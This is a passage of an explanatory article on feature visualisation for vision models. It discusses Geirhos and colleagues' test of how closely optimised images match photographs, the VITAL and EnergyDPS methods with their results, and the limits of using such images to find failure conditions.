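similarity = (r(optimised, same class) − r(different classes)) / (r(same class) − r(different classes)).

Here r(optimised, same class) compares an optimised image with photographs of its class, and the other two terms compare photographs with one another. For the class "cat", the similarity is 1 if the optimised image resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of aeroplanes do. If the three correlations were 0.32, 0.30 and 0.50, in the order they appear in the formula, the similarity would be 0.02/0.20, or 0.1.

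The similarity was roughly zero through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that it could reasonably be low in early layers, since these respond to edges and textures. But it was also low in middle layers, which earlier work had linked to parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

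That conclusion goes somewhat beyond what was measured. The correlation covers every unit in a layer, including those that respond to the grass or sofa behind a cat. An optimised image without a typical background will score lower for that reason, even if it activates the units that matter for "cat". The experiment also used only one network and one way of making the images. It does show that an optimised image is a poor substitute for a photograph, so an engineer shouldn't use one to infer which real images a model will get wrong or why.

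Geirhos and colleagues also found that someone with access to a model can alter its visualisations while barely changing its accuracy, so the visualisations are unsuitable evidence for an outside auditor. In a summary of the work, they recommend using visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. A failure condition suggested by an optimised image is one such hypothesis, and measuring the model's error rate on photographs that meet the condition can confirm that it predicts errors.

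### Newer ways of making the images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image to match reference images instead of maximising a single activation. It adjusts the image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the reference images, such as photographs of a class or the image patches that most activate a unit. To compare two distributions, it sorts the activations in each channel by size and measures the differences between the sorted lists. The method avoids repeating a pattern all over the image because that would produce too many high activations.

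For units inside the network, the method also uses layer-wise relevance propagation to weight each activation by its relevance to the unit. Without this weighting, the picture for a unit that detects beaks might include grass because many of the reference photographs of birds do.

The table shows how often the inspected ResNet-50 assigned the images to the intended class, and how often CLIP did.

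| Images | Recognised by the ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| *VITAL* | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion, which also matches activation statistics | 100% | 29.9% |
| MACO, a 2023 refinement of the usual method | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| The usual method, from *Feature Visualization* | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

Because VITAL matches activations in earlier layers, its images should follow a path through the network closer to that of photographs. But the main experiments don't include Geirhos and colleagues' test, and a good score on it would be less convincing because VITAL optimises for something similar. VITAL's images also depend on the reference images. If every photograph of a wolf has snow in it, the image for "wolf" will probably show snow whether or not the network uses it. Relevance weighting is meant to prevent this, but the image is then only as reliable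 as the attribution method used for the weighting.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain the problem with maximised images in terms of probability. The image with the highest possible activation may be unlike almost every image that activates the feature in practice. They therefore sample many images instead, each with a probability proportional to

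p(x) × exp(β × s(x)),

where p(x) is how common the image is among natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. Suppose 90% of images have an activation of 0, 9% have 1 and 1% have 2. With β = 2, the shares in the sample become 43%, 31% and 26%. Maximisation would show only images of the rarest kind.

Zhou and colleagues' method, EnergyDPS, uses an image generator to approximate p(x). They tested it on 100 features of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. Four people rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of images showed a shared meaning. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92, at similar levels of activation. Zhou and colleagues also criticise methods such as *DEXTER*, which searches for a text prompt whose generated images activate a unit, because some features have no good description in words. The objection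 is fair when the goal is to study features, but a failure condition eventually has to be put into words.

A clear meaning isn't necessarily the correct one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that preferring natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the model uses. For example, an image generator trained on ordinary photographs might never produce the blue padding that Lapuschkin and colleagues found in aeroplane pictures. Lowering β shows moderate activations, which a single maximum can't. But even a large sample doesn't show how the feature responds to other images.
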